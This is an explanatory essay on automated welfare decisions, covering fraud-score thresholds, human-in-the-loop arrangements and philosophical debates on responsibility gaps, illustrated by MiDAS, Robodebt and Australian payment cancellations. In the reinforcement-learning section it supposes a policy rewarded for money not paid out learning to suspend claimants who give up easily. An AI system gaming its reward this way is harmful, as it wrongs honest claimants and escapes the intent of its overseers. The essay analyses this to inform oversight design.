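# Automated decisions and human responsibility: when a human must stay in the loop

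## What automating a decision changes, and where a human can stand

An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person having to judge the individual case. Banks block card payments this way, and governments pay, check and stop benefits. Some automated decisions follow rules that officials wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases how to estimate something about a new one. Critics worry that when a program takes over a judgement, people lose both responsibility for what happens and a say in it. The usual remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different arrangements.

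Suppose a welfare office suspects that a woman receiving a monthly benefit is hiding a second income. It must decide whether to suspend her payments while it investigates. Suspending them could cause her to miss her rent if she is honest, but continuing them could give public money to someone who isn't entitled to it.

Real offices have handed parts of this decision to software. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS sent automated messages accusing tens of thousands of residents of wrongly taking unemployment benefits. More than 1,000 went bankrupt because they could not pay what MiDAS claimed they owed, plus fines and 400% interest, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering 3,000 false accusations.

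Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has gone less far. In an October 2026 answer, it denied using AI or machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). But it is testing a model that helps pick which claims its staff will review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Both statements can be true, since a review is not yet a fraud investigation, but the denial depends heavily on the word "directly".

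### From a prediction to a decision

For each claim, a trained model outputs an estimated probability of fraud, say p = 0.8. Someone still has to decide what the office does at 0.8. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard treatment of that step, separates estimating the probability from choosing the best action, which is then computed from the costs of being wrong. The best action need not follow the more likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

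The rule takes three lines to derive. Let c_FP be the cost of acting wrongly (a false positive: the office suspends an honest claimant) and c_FN the cost of wrongly not acting (a false negative: it goes on paying a fraudulent one). Suspending goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the payment alone goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Suspending is the cheaper of the two when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, which rearranges to

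p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the predicted probability above which the system acts. If the office considers wrongly suspending a payment nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If ten claimants all score exactly 0.9, on average nine are fraudulent and one is honest. Suspending all ten payments wrongs one honest claimant, which is as bad as missing nine frauds. Suspending none misses nine frauds, so the office is indifferent between the two. A claimant who scores 0.85 is probably committing fraud, but she keeps her payments because her score is below the threshold.

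If correct decisions also have harms or benefits, c_FP and c_FN stand for how much worse the wrong action is than the right one. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change which decision is best, so the office only has to judge how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful suspension. It doesn't have to price a missed rent payment in pounds.

That is a moral judgement, and the office makes it once for every later case. The threshold depends only on the costs, not on which claims come in, as *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out. An office that never discusses the threshold still makes this judgement if it leaves the software's default in place. In scikit-learn, a widely used library, the default is 0.5, which the library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not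 optimal". Under the formula, a threshold of 0.5 means the two costs are equal. An office that keeps the default therefore treats stopping an honest person's income as exactly as bad as missing one fraud, though few officials would endorse that view.

Who sets the costs also matters, because the office and the claimant bear different ones. Michigan now uses an AI tool to check food-aid payments before they go out, and a new federal law will make states with error rates above 6% pay part of the programme's cost. Michigan's rate last year was nearly 10%. Michigan Public reports that a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sees this as an incentive to deny benefits in error. If the office counts only its own losses, c_FP shrinks and the threshold falls, even though the model hasn't changed.

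A single threshold also treats every wrongful suspension as equally bad, though one does more harm to a claimant with no savings than to a claimant with some. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), one of several works that allow for such differences, gives each record its own threshold. In Elkan's card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not, while approving it loses the full amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2% if it was not. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. A welfare office could set thresholds by hardship in the same way, but somebody would have to write a formula for hardship, so the judgement would again be made before the case arose.

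The rule needs p to be a calibrated probability, as *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses, so that 95% of the claims scoring 0.95 are fraudulent. Scores that merely rank the claims in the right order are not enough. Suppose that only 70% of the claims scoring 0.95 are fraudulent. Suspending ten of them then wrongs three honest people, with a total weight of 27, and catches seven frauds, with a total weight of seven. By the office's own values, the rule does nearly four times as much harm as good.

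Such errors are easy to make. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, because fraud is rare and the model needs examples of it. If only 2% of real claims are fraudulent, a score of 0.9 from such a model corresponds to a true probability of roughly 16%. Elkan gives the general correction, which holds if fraudulent and honest claims each look the same in practice as they did in training. An office that skips this correction would mostly suspend honest people at a threshold meant to protect them.

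### When the system learns a whole course of action

The threshold rule treats each claim as one yes-or-no choice. Reinforcement learning can replace a person's judgement across a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. A *state* is the information available at a given moment, such as the payment history, the documents that have arrived and the days since the last letter. An *action* is something the system can do next, such as paying, sending a letter, asking for a bank statement, passing the file to a caseworker or suspending. Each action leads to a new state and a number, the reward, calculated by a formula called the *reward function*. The *policy* is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, either by trying actions in a simulation or on real claimants, or by using records of past actions.

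In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ (the discount factor, usually a little below 1) sets how much the future counts. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, an eviction ten months after a suspension weighs about a third as much as an eviction today.

The office doesn't have to set a threshold for suspending payments. The policy may suspend one claimant at p = 0.6 and leave another alone at 0.95, because in training those actions led to higher total reward later on. The method is attractive because a letter in March may well prevent a suspension in June, but it is also dangerous. Suppose the reward is simply money not paid out. If an honest claimant's payment stops and they give up on the claim, the system receives a good reward every month after that. Training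 on that reward will produce a policy that suspends people who give up easily, though no official chose to target them.

People still make choices here, but earlier and about more abstract things. They decide which facts enter the state and which actions the policy can choose from. An office can leave "suspend" off the list, so that the most the policy can do is refer the file to a caseworker. People also write the reward function, set the discount factor, and decide whether the system may experiment on real claimants or only on simulated ones. They decide when to look at the results and train again. But they no longer state in one number how bad a wrongful suspension is compared with a missed fraud. That comparison is now spread over the reward, the discount and the data, and even the people who wrote the reward function may be unable to tell what it implies for a particular claimant.

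### Gates and switches

Whether the office uses a threshold or a learned policy, it has to decide what role its caseworkers play. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes "in" from "on" the loop by the person's causal role. A human is *in the loop* if no decision can be issued without that person's contribution. A human is *on the loop* if decisions are issued by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. A human with neither role is *out of the loop*, a label that *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses for a system that never puts a question to a person and leaves nobody a way to intervene.

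An easy way to apply the test is to ask what happens when the caseworker is off sick. If the proposed suspensions pile up and every claimant is still paid, she was a gate. If the payments stop anyway, she was at most a switch. The two arrangements can look almost alike on paper. A well-known scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" just one step before "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", as though the second were only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux draw the line between these two steps, and for the claimant they are surely right, because when the office is overworked she keeps her money only under the first arrangement.

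The test applies to how the process runs in practice, even where the rules require something different. Australia makes some benefits conditional on job seekers completing set activities, and a largely automated system applies the penalties. AAP's *welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that a 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances before deciding whether to alter a payment. Nobody updated the system to match, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. It unlawfully cancelled at least 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024, and another 45 after officials had ordered a pause, according to Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025). The system cancelled these payments without the human decision that the law required.

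The answer also depends on which decision one asks about. In the British trial, staff make every decision on a selected claim, so they are a gate for stopping a payment. But if the model's list goes to the reviewers as it stands, no person judges whether a given claimant should face a review, and selection is an automated decision. Only 21% of reviews find a payment error, according to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that IBTimes UK cites, so roughly four in five people under review go through it with no error found. Passing over a claim is also an automated decision. The caseworker who must approve each suspension never sees a fraudulent claim that the fraud model scores at 0.3 and passes over.

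Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so a caseworker who approves four hundred suspensions a day without opening a file is fully in the loop. This definition is useful because it describes where a person stands in the process without assuming that she does anything worthwhile there. Further argument is needed to establish whether her sign-off amounts to meaningful human control, which is involvement strong enough for the outcome to reflect human reasons and be traceable to a responsible person. Two caseworkers at the same gate may work very differently. One reads the file and forms a view before looking at the score. The other sees the claim only through a display that the system has already sorted and highlighted, and could not have reached her judgement without it. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement complementary and the second hybrid, and note that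 the hybrid arrangement weakens the independence that a check on the system needs.

People on the loop can act at three different times. In *synchronous* oversight, a person can step in before an individual decision takes effect. A supervisor who watches tonight's pending suspensions and can pull any of them does this. So does one who releases them in weekly batches, at least if unreviewed cases go ahead by default, because a correction can still reach the case in time. In *asynchronous* oversight, a person reviews decisions after they have taken effect and changes how the system will behave from then on. An auditor who reads two hundred of last month's suspensions and gets the threshold raised from 0.9 to 0.95 helps next month's claimants. In *anticipatory* oversight, a person sets limits before the system runs, such as a rule that it may never suspend a household with a child under two,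 and revises them in light of what happens.

Only synchronous human involvement can change the decision about a claimant's payment today, and even that needs time. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel could have braked at any moment, but the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, as Chiodo and colleagues recount. Welfare caseworkers may have days to act, but they also have many files to review. A caseworker who has two eight-hour days before a batch of suspensions takes effect, and spends ten minutes on each file, can review 96 of them. If the batch holds 3,000, she can stop any one suspension, but she can't review most of them in time.

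The anticipatory kind is the most open to doubt. It includes the choices behind a threshold or a reward function, and Baum and Laux think it may remain workable for systems that act too fast or too often for anyone to follow. But it lets an office say that it has a human on the loop even when nobody looks at any claim before or after the decision. Baum and Laux partly guard against this by requiring that the limits apply to a live process in a particular setting, and that people be able to inspect the results and revise them. A choice that nobody can revisit, such as a threshold that a contractor fixed permanently at installation, is ordinary design. A threshold of 0.9 that the office reviews every quarter would count, although each suspension would still be an automated decision.

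### How much the person's answer can change

A gate determines whether anything can happen without the caseworker, but not how much she can shape what happens. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much the person can shape the result. They borrow from the theory of computation the idea of a machine that can pause and query an outside source, here a person. They count a query as real only if different answers leave different results possible, and they don't count stopping the machine altogether as a result.

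Their example is a route planner. If it shows the driver a single route to accept or reject, the set-up is *trivial monitoring*, because she can only halt the process. If it offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, her choice is an *endpoint action*, because the only real question comes at the very end and her answer is the output. In an *involved interaction*, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, does some computation, then asks when she has to arrive, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming along. Each question depends on her answers so far. The planner may end by proposing a route, the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

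The number of questions alone is a poor guide. A fixed list of twenty yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to a single choice, made at the end, from a menu of 2²⁰ (more than a million) options. Any driver could answer the questions but none could use the menu, so the theory has to take some account of what people can actually do.

In a welfare office, trivial monitoring is a screen that reads "Suspend this payment?" with buttons to proceed or cancel. An endpoint action gives the caseworker the evidence and lets them suspend the payment, reduce it, ask for bank statements, or drop the matter. In an involved interaction, the system prompts the caseworker to check whether the second adult at the address is a partner or a lodger. The caseworker phones the claimant to find out, and the system recalculates and displays a question about a deposit in May. This exchange may reveal that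 the office had entered the rent wrongly.

The two schemes classify the proceed-or-cancel screen differently. If the office requires the click, Baum and Laux class the caseworker as a gate, in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues class the same screen as trivial monitoring and equate that with being *on* the loop, because cancelling only stops the machine. That makes sense for a route planner, where a driver who rejects the only route is left without one. It fits the welfare office badly, because when the caseworker cancels a suspension the claimant gets her money, which is as much an outcome as the suspension would have been. Where the whole decision is a yes or a no, a required yes-or-no answer is better described as an endpoint action, though a limited one. Part of the criticism still holds, because the caseworker cannot ask for the bank statements, which may be the only sensible thing to do.

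Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it lets the person bring in knowledge and values at many points and makes the machine's intermediate steps easier to follow. They admit that anyone can see what the human contributed when it was one click at the end, but that after thirty exchanges it is very hard to say which answer, or which calculation in between, produced the suspension.

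### Three kinds of responsibility

That difficulty affects more than one kind of responsibility. Suppose the office suspends an honest claimant at p = 0.93 and she loses her flat. *Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame for something, and most philosophers think it requires control over what happened and knowledge of it. *Answerability* means owing the claimant the reasons for the decision and being the person she can ask for them. *Accountability* means being subject to sanctions for the decision or having a duty to repair the harm it caused.

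One person can carry all three, as a caseworker did when she read the file and stopped the payment herself. Automation tends to separate them. Michigan's settlement held the state accountable by making it repair some of the damage, but it did not establish that any particular official deserved blame. The caseworker who clicks "approve" may have to explain a score of 0.93 that she had no means of checking. The manager who chose the 0.9 threshold controlled the rule but has never heard of the claimant. If the system learned its own policy, someone may seem to deserve blame for the lost flat even though nobody, from the programmer to the minister, had the control and knowledge that blame requires. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

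## Whether a learning system leaves nobody responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument that later writers on the subject still answer. It starts with ordinary machines. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Instructions, written or simply understood, tell the user what a device will do, so a user who follows them takes over control of the device and responsibility for it. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

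1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, in ways that its makers and users neither fixed nor could foresee.
3. So some harms come from behaviour that no maker or user controlled.
4. Nobody is responsible for those harms, and blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

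In one of his examples, a set of lifts that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to the traffic in a tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it can't use that proof to predict how long one passenger will wait on a particular morning. Because such a system learns by trial and error, it will make some mistakes that a better programmer could not have prevented. A welfare office whose policy kept learning on real claimants would be in the same position as the manufacturer, with people's rent at stake.

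The obvious remedy is to have an expert check every output. Matthias rejects this in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, where he argues that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check each diagnosis. But a program can be useful even when experts are available. A fraud model, for example, can save a welfare office's caseworkers time by sorting the files they check. Matthias's stronger objection is that supervision is sometimes impossible in practice, because the machine is too fast or has information that its supervisor lacks.

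The cancer program is a poor example of a gap for another reason. Its designers chose to let it raise many false alarms so that it would miss very few cancers. A welfare office makes the same choice when it sets a threshold. Matthias thinks the programmer who made the choice cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm. Perhaps the programmer deserves no blame, but a frightened patient can still ask the designers why they accepted so many false alarms, and they can answer.

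### Sparrow's robot

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. Even without a warning, an autonomous system can make choices its programmers did not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, but the officer who sends the aircraft did not choose its target, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame him. People cannot blame the machine either, because punishing it would have to make it suffer in a way that they would take seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for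 their commanders to control them but cannot be held responsible themselves.

Matthias assumes that society will not give up learning machines and asks law and morality to adapt. Sparrow instead concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He argues that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, because an army owes its enemies at least that much respect. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible for the death and the reasons for it. A claimant who has lost her flat could reasonably make the same demand of a welfare office, though the stakes are lower.

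Sparrow's argument against blaming the officer requires a machine with much more autonomy than a fraud model has. His aircraft acts on something like its own beliefs and values, and he accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were closer to artillery. A program that outputs p = 0.93 is closer to artillery too. Matthias's argument requires only unpredictability, which is far more common, but many fraud models stop learning before they are put to use. Before such a model harms anyone, an office can run it on last year's claims and count the wrongful suspensions it would have caused. Matthias would reply that tests only show how a neural network behaves on the cases tested. That is true, but the tests still give the office a fair idea of how often the model goes wrong, so it can no longer claim that it knew nothing.

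### Blame for switching it on

Both arguments concern control at the moment when the machine acts. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, considers earlier control. In its example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but the chapter argues that he is responsible because he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. Similarly, a manager who starts using an unpredictable system can be responsible for what it does later. Because the driver controlled whether he got into the car, the example shows that earlier control can be enough for responsibility, not that responsibility needs no control.

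The chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. If a child kills civilians, most people would blame the officer who gave the child a gun, even though he could not control what the child did next. This is a persuasive reason to blame the officer, but giving a child a gun is already a serious wrong, so the example gives less reason to blame a manager who adopts a legal and well-tested system that later harms someone.

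The same problem affects the driver. Few people would blame him for the accident if he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had told him he could drive. An office might likewise test its model carefully, find that it suspends fewer honest claimants than caseworkers did, and provide emergency money for anyone wrongly suspended. If an honest claimant still loses her flat, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers find this unremarkable, because bridges also occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions.

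In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers and the public roughly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but not yet in building a system that learns. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect, while the people they harmed reasonably disagree. Courts faced a similar problem with medical negligence, and in recent decades they have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable.

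People can also disagree about what the manager had to foresee. She could not know that this claimant would lose her flat. But the Cambridge chapter holds that users are responsible for kinds of harm they foresaw or should have foreseen, and wrongly stopping an honest person's income is an obvious risk of any system that suspends benefits. An office that rewards a system for paying out less should also foresee that the system may learn to target people who give up easily. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm.

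How often that happens depends on how broadly one describes the harm. A broad description, such as "an honest person loses money", makes nearly every harm foreseeable and blame too easy, while a narrow one, such as "the system learns to send its letters when night-shift workers are least likely to answer", makes almost none foreseeable and excuses nearly everybody. A sensible test is whether the office could have found the problem by checks it had good reason to run. An office with many shift workers, for example, might have good reason to compare suspensions across working patterns. Such checks will still miss some harms, so the test reduces the gap in responsibility but doesn't close it.

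### Many hands

Another objection is that the gap has little to do with machines. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that it reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent we consider an AI system to be. One is whether a group can be responsible as a group. The other is the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what.

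The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. The Cambridge chapter uses the disaster to distinguish the problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. Several people were responsible for the deaths on the ferry, but it was difficult to find out how much each had contributed.

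Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same ferry as an example of a gap. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Da Silva therefore defines a gap as a shortfall, in which the people involved together deserve less blame than the harm seems to call for, so a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame.

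Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people take part. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death. The argument is convincing for the assassins, who both meant to kill. But if thirty officials were each slightly careless, each can be responsible for the whole harm without deserving severe blame. A claimant who lost her home as a result might still feel that the officials were blamed too little.

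A shortfall can even arise when nobody is careless. Da Silva describes a voting paradox that works just as well in a welfare office. Suppose three officers may suspend a payment only if the claimant had extra income, the income was above the limit, and she failed to report it. They vote on each question separately:

| | Extra income? | Above the limit? | Unreported? | Would suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
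| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Payment suspended |

Each officer can truthfully tell the claimant that they thought she should keep her money. The rule for combining their votes stopped it, and nobody can hold a rule responsible. Pettit would hold the organisation itself responsible. That makes sense for explanations and repayment, which an office can provide, but less sense for blame that is meant to hurt. Llorca Albareda is therefore largely right that the problem is older than machine learning. A learned model can still make it worse, because it adds a contributor that nobody can question and gives everyone else a better excuse.

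### Four gaps and what is left of them

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because responsibility is flexible enough to cover new kinds of machines. According to Da Silva, part of Tigard's case is that when there is nobody to blame, other practices, such as giving reasons, can often take the place of blame. Da Silva replies that one kind of responsibility cannot always replace another. For example, a full explanation of why the office stopped her payment does not give the claimant back her flat.

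This debate rests on a dispute about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect it to old questions about resentment, gratitude and similar reactions. If people are responsible because it makes sense to react to them this way, then changing our practices might change who is responsible. If someone must already be responsible before these reactions make sense, then resentment without a proper target is a mistake, however natural it feels. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the difficulty comes from how people think about responsibility, not from the technology.

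Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate mistakenly treats several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, some of which withstand the objections better than others.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias described, where nobody deserves blame. It is much smaller if managers can be blamed for recklessly deciding to use a system and for foreseeable kinds of harm. It remains where people took reasonable care, where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm, and where many small faults add up to a large one.

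The *moral accountability gap* arises when people can't explain decisions they are answerable for. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain her diagnosis to the patient, just as a caseworker may be unable to explain a fraud score. The objections about blame hardly address this gap, because showing that a manager was reckless to buy the system doesn't explain to the claimant why it flagged her.

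The *public accountability gap* arises when public bodies cannot or will not explain their decisions to citizens, courts or parliaments. This gap also remains, and learning is only one of its causes. When an office automates, power moves from caseworkers whom claimants can talk to towards programmers and data analysts they never meet, many of whom work for private companies. If a contract keeps a model secret, the public can be left without an explanation even when the model is easy to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which contractors for American welfare systems could not or would not disclose why their software had failed.

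The *active responsibility gap* arises before anything goes wrong, when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. Da Silva doubts that it belongs with the other gaps, and he seems right, because a manager who never asks what happens to honest claimants has neglected a duty and can be blamed. It is still a real problem, and probably the one an office can do most about.

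### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are worth having. In a tragic choice, even the right decision seriously wrongs someone. Suppose a welfare office has one emergency flat and two homeless families with equally strong claims. As Da Silva sets out the argument, people can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, make a person take it and live with the guilt, or delegate it. Danaher thinks each response is sometimes right. Delegating to a machine has a special advantage because the machine feels no anguish. It spares the caseworker that anguish, and the office may be readier to do what it should. These benefits may justify leaving nobody responsible for the family that the office turns away.

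The argument is strongest when the claims are equal, but then drawing lots would work as well. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which factors the machine should use, such as the number of children or the time already spent on the street. As with a threshold, the officials who choose those factors have made the tragic choice in advance. They feel less anguish because they never meet the families, but they are still answerable for the choice. The family that loses may also care more about having someone to appeal to than about the caseworker's guilt. Da Silva adds that a tolerable responsibility gap becomes a bad one if it leaves many people without compensation for severe harm.

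Most decisions to suspend a benefit are not tragic in this sense, because the caseworker can ask for a bank statement and keep paying in the meantime. Calling the choice tragic would excuse the office from looking for that alternative.

### Finding someone to answer

Other philosophers try to close the gap by finding someone to answer for the harm. Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. He thinks a person must answer for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

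The same applies when several people contribute. In one of Kiener's cases, an engineer, Carol, has programmed a car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the sensors sometimes mistake a gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. It would not have crashed if either of them had chosen differently, and both must answer for the crash. How much each contributed may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the victim should ask first, but both have that duty regardless.

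This is the most useful of the proposals for a welfare office because it separates answering from blame, and officials may be more willing to talk if they don't have to admit fault. But Kiener accepts very short answers, such as that the person did their best and the failure was beyond their control. A claimant could hear this from a programmer, a data analyst, a caseworker and a manager and still not know why her payment stopped. An office would have to require one named person to collect the answers and give her a complete explanation.

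Da Silva, drawing on earlier work by Kiener, describes a dilemma for the idea that someone could fill a responsibility gap by volunteering to take the blame. If the head of an office was at fault, she was already responsible and there was no gap. If she was not at fault, it is hard to see how volunteering could make her blameworthy, though she can still apologise for the office, resign or arrange repayment. The philosopher David Enoch, who defends taking responsibility after the fact, agrees that nobody can choose to accept blame.

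In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) proposes that responsibility should fall mainly on people who deliberately did what later made the situation uncontrollable and who expected to benefit personally. Gong holds that in theory every gap contains at least one such person. The rule works well for a contractor who earns a commission on each recovered debt, but less well for a civil servant on a fixed salary who approves a bad system because she believes in it. She may have had more control than the contractor, but she expects no personal benefit, unless a good reputation counts as one.

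### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in the welfare system from 2015 to 2019, is a real case on which to test these arguments. The program averaged incomes and did not learn, though its nickname suggests a machine that acted on its own. It divided the yearly income in a person's tax office record evenly across 26 fortnights. Benefits depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, so the result was often wrong. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and then correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight of her claim.

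Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax records and reported income was a reason to investigate. Officers contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer, whom they could require to supply pay records. They sometimes fell back on averaging, but the process did not depend on it. They completed about 20,000 reviews a year. Under Robodebt the government sent about that many letters a week, which it could do because it had removed the officer who checked the payslips. Recipients, now the only people likely to stop a false debt, had to prove online that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the yearly total, the program used the average and raised a debt.

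The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was crude, cruel, unfair and unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the 2015 proposal to cabinet did not disclose this. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view, and it kept raising debts by averaging. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

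Matthias's argument does not apply to Robodebt. Anyone could have used simple arithmetic to predict what the program would do, officials could have stopped it on any day, and some of them had good reason to think it unlawful. Its responsibility gap was organisational. One department designed the policy, another ran it, lawyers gave advice that others left out, and recipients had no officer who knew their case and owed them an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies can produce such gaps without any learning system. With a learned model, officials could also have made the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the false debts.

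Correcting the wrongful debts took a class action and a royal commission, though an officer could have done it by telephone at the start. The Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund what it had collected, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the royal commission.

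As in Michigan, compensation from public money does not settle who deserves blame. The royal commission referred several people to other authorities for possible action. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025, more than five years after the scheme ended.

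## Who answers when a person follows or rejects an algorithm's advice

Robodebt removed the officers who used to check payslips. Many offices instead keep officers to decide every case and give them a system's advice. If that advice is usually better than the officers' own judgement, it is hard to say what they add and what they should answer for, even though having a person decide looks safer.

Suppose an officer working alone is right about 80% of claims and the system is right about 90%. The question is whether to suspend a payment, yes or no. Their errors are independent, so knowing that one is wrong reveals nothing about whether the other is. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

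- The system is right and the officer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of claims.
- The officer is right and the system wrong in 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of claims.

They therefore disagree on 26% of claims, and the system is right in about 69% of those (0.18 / 0.26). If the officer knows nothing else and only wants to be right as often as possible, she should always defer to the system. She will then be right 90% of the time, the same as the system alone.

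Her opinion still contains information. When she and the algorithm agree, they are right about 97% of the time (0.72 / 0.74). If she forms a view, defers to the algorithm and records that she disagreed, the office knows which decisions are more likely to be wrong and can phone those claimants first. If she accepts the advice without forming a view, the office loses that information, and she may have no reasons of her own to give.

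Always deferring can also be a mistake. Suppose one claim in five is fraudulent, and that the officer and the system are each as accurate on honest claims as on fraudulent ones. Out of 1,000 claims:

| Rule | Honest claimants suspended | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 160 | 40 |
| System alone, or an officer who always defers | 80 | 20 |
| Suspend only if both agree | 16 | 56 |

Requiring agreement produces 72 errors instead of 100, and far fewer of the kind that the office considers nine times as bad. This advantage isn't visible in the 69% figure, which averages two kinds of disagreement. The system is right only 36% of the time when it recommends suspending a payment that the officer would continue, because most claimants are honest, but 90% of the time when it recommends continuing a payment that she would suspend. She should therefore accept its advice to continue a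 payment and be much slower to accept its advice to suspend one.

In practice, the officer and the system rarely err independently, since they may work from the same misleading file. If she were wrong on every claim the system got wrong, the system would be right whenever they disagreed, and her opinion could never improve a decision.

### What the officer owes an explanation for

If an officer follows a system's advice to suspend a payment and the advice proves right, a fraudulent payment stops and few people will ask her anything. She deserves little credit if she never opened the file. The claimant can still ask why the payment stopped, and the officer may be unable to explain.

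If a caseworker follows the system's advice and it proves wrong, an honest claimant could miss the rent. The caseworker may deserve no blame if she checked what she could and had good reason to trust the system, though she still owes the claimant an explanation and some help in putting things right. But if she ignored a letter in the file that explained a suspicious deposit, she can't defend herself by pointing out that the system is right nine times in ten, because she had evidence about this claim that the overall accuracy rate doesn't reflect.

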